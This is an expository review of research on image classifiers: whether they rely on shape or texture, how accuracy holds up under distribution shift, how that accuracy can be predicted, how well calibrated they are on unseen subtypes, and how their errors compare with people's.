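Comparing the columns of the table assumes that each alteration removes a similar amount of useful information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that a large drop in accuracy may mean that the network relies heavily on a cue, or just that the alteration did a lot of damage. They estimated the damage without using the networks under test. They described each picture by a fixed set of measurements of its coarse and fine patterns, and computed

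J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

A high J means that the categories are easy to tell apart. The damage from an alteration is

damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues then compared blur, which weakens texture, with a distortion that disrupts shape by bending the picture. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur. They concluded that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' result.

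However, besides matching the damage, Jiang and colleagues replaced the shuffle with bending, which moves parts of the object without cutting them up, so many local shapes may survive. They also replaced the edge-preserving filter with ordinary blur. On Burgert and colleagues' measure, ordinary blur kept 66% of the shape information and the edge-preserving filter kept 80%, so some of the loss under blur may come from damage to shape. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the alterations and measurements they chose. Their objection still weakens any ranking of cues based on unmatched alterations, including the comparison of 28% with 80%.

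### Problems with the shape-bias score

Kim, Lee and colleagues re-examined the cue-conflict images in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (March 2026) and found problems with both the shape and texture cues. Networks that identified the shapes in these images well also tended to do well on edge drawings, but not on silhouettes, so "shape" here seems to mean mostly local contours. People asked to name both cues identified the shape in 78% of cases but the texture in only 42%. The strong human shape bias may therefore partly reflect textures that were hard to recognise.

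Another problem with the score is that it is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of mixtures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 8/10, or 80%, the same as a network that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A rise in shape bias may therefore mean only that the network has become worse at recognising texture. Kim and colleagues saw something similar. As they stored networks' parameters with less and less precision, accuracy on ImageNet fell while shape bias rose.

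The test also ignores most of the labels a network can give. If a network's highest-scoring label is "rabbit", which is not on the test's list, and its second is "cat", which is, the test records "cat". With the restricted list, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks identified the shape in 20% of mixtures on average and the texture in 30%. With all labels allowed, the figures were 4% and 21%. Calculated from these averages, shape bias falls from 40% to 16%, so correcting this flaw alone would make the networks look more biased towards texture.

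Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue in a separate image. The shape images are white contours on black, taken from ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses. The texture images are rearranged patches from inside objects of ten other classes, such as strawberries. In each image, the researchers find the rank r of the right label among all the labels the network can give, and compute

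shape sensitivity = average of 1/r over the shape images

Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 on three images would give a shape sensitivity of (1 + ½ + ¼)/3 = 0.58. Texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, and texture preference is one minus shape preference. The researchers report the sensitivities as well as the ratio, so readers can distinguish a network that is bad at both cues from one that is good at both.

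On REFINED-BIAS, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Adversarial training, in which networks train on images with tiny changes designed to fool them, raised shape bias on the cue-conflict images, but on REFINED-BIAS it did not significantly change the preference or improve sensitivity to either cue. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50, those more sensitive to both shape and texture tended to be more accurate on ImageNet.

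The balanced score of 0.49 compares shape in one set of classes with texture in another, so it doesn't show that the network would use shape and texture equally on a photograph of a cat. The researchers chose each set because its cue was distinctive. When they included less distinctive classes, the effects of different training methods became mixed and statistically insignificant. They also judged the test partly by whether it gave the results they expected for each training method, which is weaker support than an independent check would be.

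### What survives of the texture claim

Convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training rely heavily on small local features, including both textures and parts, and make little use of how these fit together. The evidence supports this claim, which is narrower than the one in the 2018 title. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models can use the arrangement of features. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Only the arrangement distinguishes the two pictures. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects correctly out of nine categories, which guessing would achieve about 1% of the time.

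A standard ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. Stylised training greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. A network can therefore have a high shape bias without being good at recognising global shape, perhaps because it has learned to ignore texture and use local contours instead.

Researchers still disagree about whether the limitation comes from the design of the networks. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that it does, and that more data will not fix it. Kayyam trained small networks to separate striped squares from dotted circles, so either cue was enough. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks classified the images by texture. The experiment was tightly controlled and shows a preference for texture, but it is weak evidence that convolution is the cause. A vision transformer, which can combine information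 from distant patches, and a simple network without convolutional filters also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

Changes in training have also had a large effect on networks of the same design. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a near-human shape bias in a ResNet-50 trained to imitate the development of human vision. Kayyam argues in response to such results that this kind of training changes a network's behaviour but leaves the underlying mechanism intact. The anagram scores after stylised training are consistent with this argument.

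The results for transformers are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Doshi and colleagues compared two vision transformers of the same type and size, with ImageNet accuracies of 76.4% and 75.0%. The first, trained on labelled images, scored 23.6% on the anagrams. The second, SigLIP, was trained on web images and their captions and scored 77.8%. The best of the 86 models came close to human performance, so by 2025 the weakness was no longer common to all neural networks.

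Doshi and colleagues also investigated how DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels, recognised the anagrams. In selected layers, they let each small patch of the image use information only from its nearest neighbours. Doing this in the middle layers sharply reduced the anagram score. When they instead blocked the nearest neighbours and left the distant connections, the score hardly changed. Because they intervened in the network itself, this is good evidence that its success depended on combining information from distant parts of the object.

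## Measuring robustness and predicting failure

The tests described so far needed shifted images with correct labels. A hospital about to install a classifier often has only unlabelled images from its own scanners, or no images yet. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation methods by what data is available. Researchers can measure accuracy directly if they have labelled shifted images. If the images are unlabelled, they can try to predict accuracy from how the model responds to them. If they have no shifted images, they have to rely on properties of the model or its training data.

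The simplest way to predict which model will do best after a shift is to pick the one with the best in-distribution accuracy. This works very well for some shifts and fails badly for others, partly because of shortcuts.

### Reproduced, restyled and filtered test sets

A classifier's measured robustness depends partly on how people chose the shifted images. Some test sets reproduce an existing one. To make ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs for ImageNet's classes, following the original procedure as closely as they could. It has three versions of 10,000 images each. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) notes that even small differences in procedure change accuracy substantially in such reproductions.

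Other test sets show familiar classes in a different style. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes in forms such as artworks, cartoons and toys, and ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 sketches of all 1,000 classes.

ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes. To make the test difficult, its makers kept photographs that a leading model of the time had misclassified, according to *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025). This biases comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each label 80% of a large pool of photographs correctly, and the test keeps only those that A got wrong. A then scores 0%. B scores 80% if its errors are unrelated to A's, and 50% if it fails on half of the photographs that A failed on. Filtering by B's errors instead would reverse the ranking, although the models are equally accurate on the full pool.

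A low score on ImageNet-A can mean that a model resembles the one used to choose the images. Ollikka and colleagues also used a neural network to select their poses, so a low score on those poses can likewise reflect similarity to that network.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained many models on the same dataset, measured each model's accuracy on an in-distribution test and a shifted test, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. They used more than 3,000 models in all, including older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the training images most similar to it.

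For several shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line once the researchers rescaled both axes with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹(accuracy). Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The transform turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. It stretches the scale near 100%, so that a straight line doesn't run into the upper limit on accuracy.

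The table shows how well a line fits. R² is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

| Training images | Shifted test | Models | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a reproduction | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
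| Camera traps only | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, training longer, using a larger network or using more images from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it. Most of the lines lie below the diagonal, so models lose a predictable amount of accuracy under the shift.

Some of the drop in accuracy on the CIFAR-10 reproductions comes from training on CIFAR-10. Networks trained only on ImageNet, which should give no advantage on either test set, showed a smaller gap between the two. Some gap remained, so the new images also seem to be harder for networks, although people do about equally well on both sets.

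Miller and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to show how a line can arise. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each image is a point in d dimensions. The points of class y scatter around the centre yμ with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then satisfies

Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

The shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and adds a step of size β in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new centre and spread gives

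Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is nearly zero. The other terms give a line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% in-distribution accuracy falls to 91.9% under the shift, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the weights the classifiers have learned. A shift that reverses a shortcut violates this assumption because it changes a feature the classifiers use heavily.

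The model also assumes that the shift doesn't change how the pixels vary together, except in overall scale. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent in every pixel, and 0.93 when the noise varied together across pixels in the same way as real CIFAR-10 images.

### Effective robustness

If OOD accuracy usually rises with in-distribution accuracy, a new training method may do better under a shift just because it produces a better classifier in general. In 2020, Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness to separate the two. It is the model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for it:

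effective robustness = OOD accuracy − Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b)

where a and b are the slope and intercept of a line fitted to ordinary models trained only on the in-distribution data. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a = 0.9 and b = −0.4. For model A, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84, so the line gives 0.9 × 0.84 − 0.4 = 0.36, and Φ(0.36) is 64%.

| Model | In-distribution | Predicted OOD | Actual OOD | Drop in accuracy | Effective robustness |
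| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 64.0% | 72% | 8 points | +8.0 points |
| B | 90% | 77.4% | 76% | 14 points | −1.4 points |
| C | 60% | 43.2% | 46% | 14 points | +2.8 points |

B and C lose the same number of points, but the line predicts a smaller loss for a model as accurate as B. Relative mean corruption error is also meant to account for differences in clean accuracy, but it compares every network with AlexNet rather than with models of similar accuracy.

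B still has the highest OOD accuracy, so it is the best choice for someone who just needs a classifier that works on the shifted images. Effective robustness is more useful to researchers who want to know whether a method did more than raise accuracy in general.

The result depends on which models define the line and is harder to interpret for a model also trained on other data. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet kept models on the same line for CIFAR-10 and for satellite images, but moved camera-trap models to a different one. They suggest this is because ImageNet shows objects from more viewpoints than fixed cameras do, while extra viewpoints would not help with satellite images, which are always taken from above. CLIP models were slightly above the CIFAR-10 line.

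### Equally accurate models that fail differently

For some shifts, in-distribution and shifted accuracy don't follow a linear trend, so there is no line from which to measure robustness. In Camelyon17, the classifier must detect tumour tissue in small images of breast tissue from several hospitals. The shifted test uses images from a hospital outside the training set, which stains and scans its slides differently. Among Miller and colleagues' models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

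Neither averaging each kind of model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it considerably. Some of the spread may come from the test set. Images cut from the same slide look alike, so a model that fails on one is likely to fail on many. When the researchers imitated this with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, adding them to the test set increased the spread much more than adding them to the training set.

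D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied the same problem in a more controlled way. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the in-distribution test but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest severity.

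| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ImageNet showed no clear relation to its accuracy on corrupted images, and high accuracy on one type of corruption did not reliably predict high accuracy on another.

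The spread on ObjectNet was much smaller, but the average does not reflect all of the differences between copies of a model. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the shared classes, and to 50.9% of ObjectNet photographs.

These results help separate two explanations for a failure. If a model must use a shortcut to be accurate on the training data, all the copies should fail in the same way. But if accurate models can rely on different features, the seed can determine which ones each copy uses, and the copies should fail differently. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies failed differently in every application they examined, including medical ones. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from that camera did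 not seem to explain the difference. The evidence was weaker for skin conditions. Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than overall, but for most types this could have been sampling noise.

These findings are compatible with the linear trends that Miller and colleagues found. Their models covered a wide range of accuracies, and in-distribution accuracy can separate good models from bad ones over such a range, but not 50 copies whose ImageNet scores differ by a few tenths of a point. Developers are often in the second situation, choosing between several models that all passed the usual test.

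Seed variation also makes small reported improvements less convincing. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons between medical imaging methods whose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between one model from each method then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 points, even on an unlimited test set. If one model leads by 1 point, there is roughly a 24% chance that the other method is really as good or better. They concluded that a lead generally needs to exceed 3 points to be convincing, and more on small test sets. They took the figure of 1 point from studies with a few hundred images, so it may be too high for larger studies.

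### When higher accuracy predicts worse failure

Accuracy on in-distribution images and accuracy on shifted images can also be negatively correlated. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports this in several real datasets. Choosing the model with the best in-distribution score can therefore mean choosing one of the worst for the shifted images.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified one set of conditions under which networks that are more accurate in-distribution are less accurate OOD. They used handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label, and gave some training images the wrong label. They trained networks until these had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, and then tested them on correctly labelled digits whose colour was less strongly correlated with the label. Networks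 with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

The relation also reversed in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label and half of the training images had random label errors. It was positive when there were no wrong labels, and positive but weaker when the networks stopped short of memorising them. The shortcut from region to label was therefore not enough to reverse the relation on its own, but there was also evidence that it was necessary in these datasets.

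A network cannot fit a wrong label with features that point to the right one, so it gives small weights to many nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the task. Their effects mostly cancel out on in-distribution images, but a distribution shift can change many of these features at once, and then their effects add up.

Suppose a network classifies an image correctly with a score of 2, and its answer changes if the score falls below zero. The network puts a weight of 0.1 on each of n nuisance features, and the shift moves each feature by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score. The score therefore falls by 0.05n, to 1.5 with 10 nuisance features, which leaves the answer correct, and to −3 with 100, which makes it wrong. Sanyal and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear classifiers, in which the probability of an error approaches 1 as the number of nuisance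 features grows.

The proof requires the shift to push against the weights on average. Shifts in either direction can do harm, though, because lowering all scores harms images of one class and raising them harms images of the other. More data does not necessarily help, because if the share of wrong labels stays the same, a larger dataset gives the model more of them to memorise. In the paper's simulation with wrong labels, in-distribution accuracy rose with the size of the dataset while OOD accuracy fell.

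### What a straight line can hide

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the straight-line relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on popular benchmarks shows a weakness of the benchmarks, rather than that shortcuts rarely matter in practice.

In the earlier Waterbirds example, the rule that uses only the background beats the rule that uses only the bird when test images have the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set, but loses to it on the balanced test. A shift that tests reliance on the background should therefore disrupt the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. If the shift only blurs every photograph slightly, both rules lose accuracy and may well keep their order. Such a benchmark cannot show the benefit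 of removing a shortcut, because the shortcut still works in the test.

Salaudeen and colleagues derived conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and showed that when these conditions hold, accuracy on the original data should not have a strong positive correlation with accuracy on the shifted data. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined do show this correlation, which could explain why training methods designed to avoid spurious correlations seldom beat ordinary training on them. For future tests, they recommend in the final version of the paper looking for events, such as a pandemic, that naturally changed the spurious correlations.

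Models can fall on a straight line and still rely on shortcuts. If they all rely on the same shortcut to a similar degree, they lose accuracy together, and the line lies further below the diagonal.

A benchmark's average accuracy can also hide images that reveal a shortcut. Suppose that a better in-distribution model raises accuracy from 50% to 90% on half of the shifted images and lowers it from 70% to 60% on the other half. Average accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, which hides the drop on the second half. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for subsets like that second half. In widely used benchmarks, it found groups of images, sometimes more than half of the shifted test set, on which higher in-distribution accuracy predicted lower OOD accuracy. MIT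 LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes a medical example from this work, in which chest X-ray models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest.

These researchers chose images by how models performed on them, as was done for ImageNet-A, and a search through enough images will find some on which good models fail by chance. They report that their subsets are semantically coherent, which would be unlikely by chance alone.

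### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled images

Some methods estimate OOD accuracy from the model's responses to the new, unlabelled images. No such method can work for every shift, so each must rely on assumptions about the shift. For example, the star and moon training set and unlabelled pictures of stars in new positions are not enough to tell whether the correct labels depend on location or shape. The network's accuracy is 100% if they depend on location and close to zero if they depend on shape.

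One common method predicts a classifier's accuracy on new images from its confidence, the probability it assigns to the label it chooses. The method assumes that confidence relates to accuracy in the same way on new images as on in-distribution ones. If a model is right on 80% of its labelled in-distribution images, the method finds the confidence level that 80% of those images exceed. If only 65% of the new images exceed that level, the method predicts 65% accuracy.

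Another method measures how often two models agree, which requires no labels. For many shifts, the agreement rate follows a line like the one for accuracy. A third method makes slightly altered copies of each new image and checks how often the model's label stays the same.

Yu and colleagues' ODP-Bench, from October 2025, compares ten methods on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets, two of which contain text instead of images. For each dataset, the researchers ranked the models by predicted and by actual accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Here are the results for the three methods above on some of the datasets:

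| Shifted images | Confidence level | Agreement | Altered copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Camera traps at new locations | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 |
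| CheXpert chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 |

The methods do well on corruptions, the type of shift that earlier studies used most. They are much less reliable on many natural shifts, and worst on the last two datasets, where they are tested on the group that a spurious correlation harms. Only one of the ten methods scored above 0.7 on Waterbirds, and that method scored −0.75 on CheXpert.

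Natural shifts are not always hard to predict, however. On NICO++, which shows objects against different backgrounds such as grass, rock and water, nine of the ten methods exceeded 0.7. Yu and colleagues suggest that these backgrounds change the images greatly but have little effect on the relation between image and label.

The researchers attribute the failures on groups to overconfidence. On CelebA, for instance, models trained in the ordinary way confidently label the rare blond men "not blond". A model that relies more on gender as a shortcut can be both more confident and more often wrong, which reverses the ranking. To test whether small group size was the cause, they also predicted accuracy separately for each category of another dataset, where the groups had no strong spurious correlation. The methods worked there, so small group size alone did not explain the failures.

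### Predicting accuracy from the training source alone

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, published in September, try to rank models without any images from the new source. They show each model pairs of images from the original source and compare its outputs, which are lists of probabilities. Let SV be the average squared distance between the outputs for two images of the same class, and AV the average for two images of different classes. Then

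STAMP = 1 − SV / AV

The score is 1 if the classifier gives all images of a class the same output, and 0 if its outputs differ as much within a class as between classes.

Across 27 ImageNet models, the score's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.984 on ObjectNet, and at least 0.905 on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C and a set of household photographs from around the world. The correlations were still between 0.66 and 0.95 after the researchers controlled for ImageNet accuracy, so ImageNet accuracy did not fully explain them.

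They also tested STAMP on 44 chest X-ray models, using pairs of X-rays from the same patient instead of the same class. STAMP predicted performance well on three outside collections (correlations of 0.84 to 0.86) but poorly on a fourth, used to test only pneumonia detection (0.31). A version of STAMP restricted to pneumonia reached 0.66 there. Ranking the models by their performance on the original hospital's labelled X-rays worked about as well as STAMP, with an average correlation of 0.727 compared with 0.715, but STAMP needs no disease labels.

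Mahbub and Biswas argue that models relying on spurious correlations respond inconsistently to images with the same meaning. Their argument holds only if the spurious feature varies between the two images in a pair. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images of each bird have the matching background. Suppose both rules from the earlier example always answer with complete confidence. The background rule has an SV of 0.19 and an AV of 1.81, which gives a score of 0.90. The bird rule, which is right 90% of the time, has an SV of 0.36 and an AV of 1.64, which gives 0.78. STAMP would rank the background rule higher, although that rule does much worse on the balanced test. A high score for an ImageNet model therefore does not rule out a shortcut that nearly always accompanies the label in the original data.

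### Confidence on unseen subtypes

Confidence-based prediction can fail, so it is useful to know when a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (August 2026), Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu tested calibration on ordinary-looking photographs of unfamiliar kinds of object. They trained networks to recognise broad categories using some subtypes of each, then tested them on others. For example, a network might learn "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars and then see a ship, which it should also label "vehicle".

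On three of the four image sources, accuracy was 29 to 40 points lower on the unseen subtypes, while confidence was only 7 to 16 points lower. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on 25 broad ImageNet categories fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. On iNaturalist, which has thousands of training species, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points and confidence by 2 to 4.

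Su and colleagues corrupted pictures of the familiar subtypes until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on the unseen ones. Confidence fell more under corruption, by an average of 17.3 points compared with 9.9 for unseen subtypes. This fits the ODP-Bench results, where confidence predicts accuracy well under corruption but poorly under many other shifts.

Adjusting the confidence afterwards helped only partly. The standard correction lowers all confidence values by a common rule tuned on labelled images of familiar subtypes. On the 25 categories, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on unseen subtypes from 21.7 to 17.8 points. Unseen subtypes were also hard to detect. A confidence threshold that flagged 5% of images of familiar subtypes flagged at most 16% of images of unseen ones. In the network's representation, unseen subtypes looked slightly less unusual than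 familiar ones, perhaps because training on broad labels had suppressed differences between subtypes.

Overconfidence was much lower for categories with many training subtypes, such as dogs, which had 117, than for those with few. To check that this was not just an effect of having more images, the researchers kept the number of images per category fixed and increased the number of subtypes from one to four. The rise in calibration error on unseen subtypes shrank from 31 to 23 points.

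All the main results come from networks trained from scratch. When training started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, calibration error on the 25 categories rose by 12.8 points instead of 19.2, and unseen subtypes were easier to detect, but accuracy fell by about as much as it did when training from scratch. Su and colleagues did not test models trained on images and text from the web.

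## Comparing a model's errors with people's errors

Accuracy measures how many images a classifier gets wrong, but not which ones. Two observers who each mislabel 10 of 100 photographs might fail on the same 10 or have no errors in common. If they share most of their errors, the same image properties probably make recognition hard for both, whereas observers with no shared errors are probably using different features. Researchers therefore compare models with people image by image to see whether a model that matches people's accuracy also recognises objects in a similar way.

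### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It uses only whether each observer was right or wrong on each image. Observed agreement is the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. Two accurate observers will often agree by chance, so the measure corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

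If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose a person labels 90 of 100 images correctly, a model labels 80 correctly, and they are either both right or both wrong on 80. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 72 images and both wrong on about 2, so the expected agreement is 74%. Then κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. They are both wrong on 5 images rather than the expected 2.

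A κ of 1 means the two observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret the values in between by supposing that one observer copies the other's result (right or wrong) on some images and is right or wrong independently on the rest. If both have the same accuracy, κ is the share of results copied.

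A high κ does not prove that two observers use the same strategy. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to Quicksort and Mergesort, which produce the same sorted list by different steps. Some images, such as heavily blurred ones, are also hard for almost any strategy, so observers with different strategies can make errors on the same images. A κ near zero is stronger evidence that the strategies differ, if the observers have similar accuracies.

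The researchers applied the measure to the images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, counting the shape's category as correct. κ averaged 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between people and a standard ResNet-50. It was 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections whose designers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 with each other, so the brain-inspired design made almost no difference on this test.

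### Results on seventeen kinds of altered image

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated pictures and several kinds of noise. Ninety people made 85,120 decisions in a laboratory. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain, and then chose one of 16 categories.

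The table shows results for some of the models. The averages for people on the same benchmark come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026).

| Observer | Training images | Accuracy | κ with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | | 72% | 0.43 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
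| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

Noisy Student was more accurate than people and much more accurate than AlexNet, but its errors were no more similar to people's than AlexNet's were. CLIP was about as accurate as people and had the highest κ with them of any model, but this was still well below people's κ with each other.

The averages combine two patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and the shape-texture mixtures, more accurate models also made errors that were more like people's. On the other 12 sets, which include noise, rotation and altered contrast, the errors of more accurate models were no more like people's.

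Models' errors often resembled each other more than they resembled people's errors, and much of this similarity seems to come from the models' training data. On edge drawings, κ was 0.68 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, both trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. It was only 0.10 between two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary pictures and the other on stylised ones. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts. The difference between the pairs was much smaller on silhouettes, where κ was 0.71 for the first pair and 0.67 for the second.

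### Unequal accuracy and small samples

κ still depends on accuracy after the correction for chance. In the worked example, agreement would be highest if all 10 of the person's errors fell among the model's 20. The two would then agree on 90 images, and κ would be 0.62. If the model were right on only 20 images, κ could not exceed about 0.05, even if the same images were hardest for both. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, a 2025 paper on comparing networks with brains, attributes the low early values at least partly to such differences in accuracy.

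Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people classify correctly about half the time. With human accuracy at 50%, κ equals the share of results copied from people, whatever the model's overall accuracy. They also recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, because with 400 images the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and models.

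The gap between people and models remained after resampling the 2021 data, but every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The table is therefore stronger evidence that models made different errors from people than it is for any ranking of models with similar scores.

By 2026, a few models had reached the human level of κ on one of these tests. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes and compared their answers with those of ten people from an earlier study. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, had a κ at or above the human average of 0.489, while the other 30 typically had about 78% of the human value. Eighty images are too few for precise estimates, and in 2021 silhouettes were already among the images on which more accurate models made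 more human-like errors. On a newer set of distortions, *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people.

A classifier can have a low κ and still have learned the intended concept. Suppose it correctly labels 98% of birds in any pose and against any background, and its few errors are unrelated to people's. Its κ with people would be close to zero, but it would still reliably distinguish waterbirds from landbirds under the changes the task is meant to cover. Showing that it lacked the concept would require clearly visible birds that it mislabels in the way expected of a model that relies on a shortcut. Error consistency measures whether a model recognises birds as people do, which is a stricter requirement than having learned the concept.

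### Performance and competence

A model can also fail a test because of how the test works. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a test. Limits such as poor memory or a short viewing time can lower a system's performance even when it has the relevant knowledge.

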